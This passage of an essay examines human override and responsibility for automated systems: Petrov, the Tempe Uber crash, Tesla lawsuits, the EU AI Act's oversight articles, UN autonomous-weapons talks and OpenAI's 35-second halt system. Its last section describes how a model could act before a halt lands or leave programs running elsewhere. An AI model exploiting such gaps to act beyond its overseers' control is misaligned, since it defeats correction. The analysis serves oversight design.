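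The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had better grounds for doubt in 1983, when an early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a first strike, but the system showed only a few. He also knew that the system was new. He correctly reported a false alarm. His power to reject the system's conclusion was useful because he had information that did not come from the system.

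### Legal responsibility and moral responsibility

Courts and investigators ask questions that overlap with the philosophical question about control but differ from it. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover. Its statement that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause of the Tempe crash is therefore neither a legal nor a moral verdict. Vasquez pleaded guilty as part of an agreement, so no jury decided whether she could have saved Herzberg.

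The Florida percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided a sum of money. Moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided that way. If a driver and a company could each have prevented a death and neither had an excuse, both may be fully to blame. We may learn even less about control from the punitive damages. The three attorneys general object to them, arguing that they could discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits them to three times the compensation. Neither argument depends on what McGee or Tesla could have done.

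The law can also hold someone liable for a device that nobody could override. Oxford Political Review describes a claims commission that awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines after its war with Eritrea. The commission did not think that the lack of human oversight after the mines were laid broke the chain of responsibility. Those who lay mines control where they put them, and the award suggests that this control can be enough for liability.

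A few well-known accidents can't show how often people with an override are able to use it. These cases attracted attention because someone died, and investigators don't write long reports about trips on which the operator braked in time or the program needed no help. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the Iraq war, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

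Settlements further narrow the set of cases that reach a verdict. Tesla has settled other lawsuits over fatal crashes shortly before trial, including one over a car that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). When a case does reach a jury, either side can win. In 2023 a California jury found Autopilot not responsible for a fatal crash, Fortune (2023) reports. Tesla had argued that the driver had been drinking and might not have switched the system on.

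Accidents like these also cannot test Frankfurt's argument about unavoidable acts, because in each case somebody could, at least for a while, have prevented the harm by acting differently. The nearest real counterpart to Black is an alert operator supervising a machine that brakes by itself, and in that case there is no accident to investigate.

### What the rules require

Legislators have mostly responded by requiring an override. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must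 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The Act exempts military systems and leaves road vehicles largely to separate EU rules, so Article 14 would not have directly covered a Patriot battery, a Tesla or Uber's test car even if it had been in force.

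Article 14 might not have helped in the Uber case. The car already had a way to stop the program, and Vasquez had been trained to use it. The article also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but someone can know about this tendency and still succumb to it. It sets no minimum time between a warning and the last moment at which an override would work, so a regulator would have to decide, case by case, whether two seconds counted as effective oversight.

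No international agreement of this kind covers weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

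The drafters will have to decide whether human control requires an override at all. Oxford Political Review lists the ability to supervise a weapon and potentially abort its operation among the criteria for meaningful human control. Wood would disagree because he thinks a commander can control a weapon well enough through the limits she sets before launch. The Patriot case gives some support to both sides, because human control over that launch did not save the Tornado, but better information might have.

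### Thirty-five seconds

AI companies also build overrides for software. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that a central system can stop a model's output in a computing job, such as a training run, within 35 seconds of a halt order. During such a job, the model may be writing text or issuing commands to other software.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order to halt. Before that, a person or a monitoring program has to notice that something is wrong, and someone may have to decide what to do about it. If noticing takes a minute and deciding takes 20 seconds, the halt takes effect up to 115 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and it can prevent only the acts that the model has not finished by then.

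If a model is copying a large collection of files over several hours, a halt after two minutes would prevent nearly all of the copying. The same goes for a training run that is slowly making a model worse. But a model can delete a file or send a message with a single command. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce another 3,500 tokens in the 35 seconds after the order, which is enough for a great many commands. (At 44 mph, the car in Tempe would have travelled almost 700 metres in that time.)

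Stopping a model's output may also not stop everything the model has set in motion. If it has already started a program on another computer, that program could continue until someone stops it separately. Like the shuttle's stop button, the halt system controls whether the machine continues but does not undo what the machine has done.

For quick or irreversible acts, people need to set limits in advance or approve each command before it runs. OpenAI now also sets such a limit by running its frontier training without live internet access. As long as the isolation holds, a model can't send a harmful message to the outside world, even before the halt system can act. With the halt system alone, staff have regulative control over whether a long act is completed, but they can at most prevent the model from repeating a very short one.
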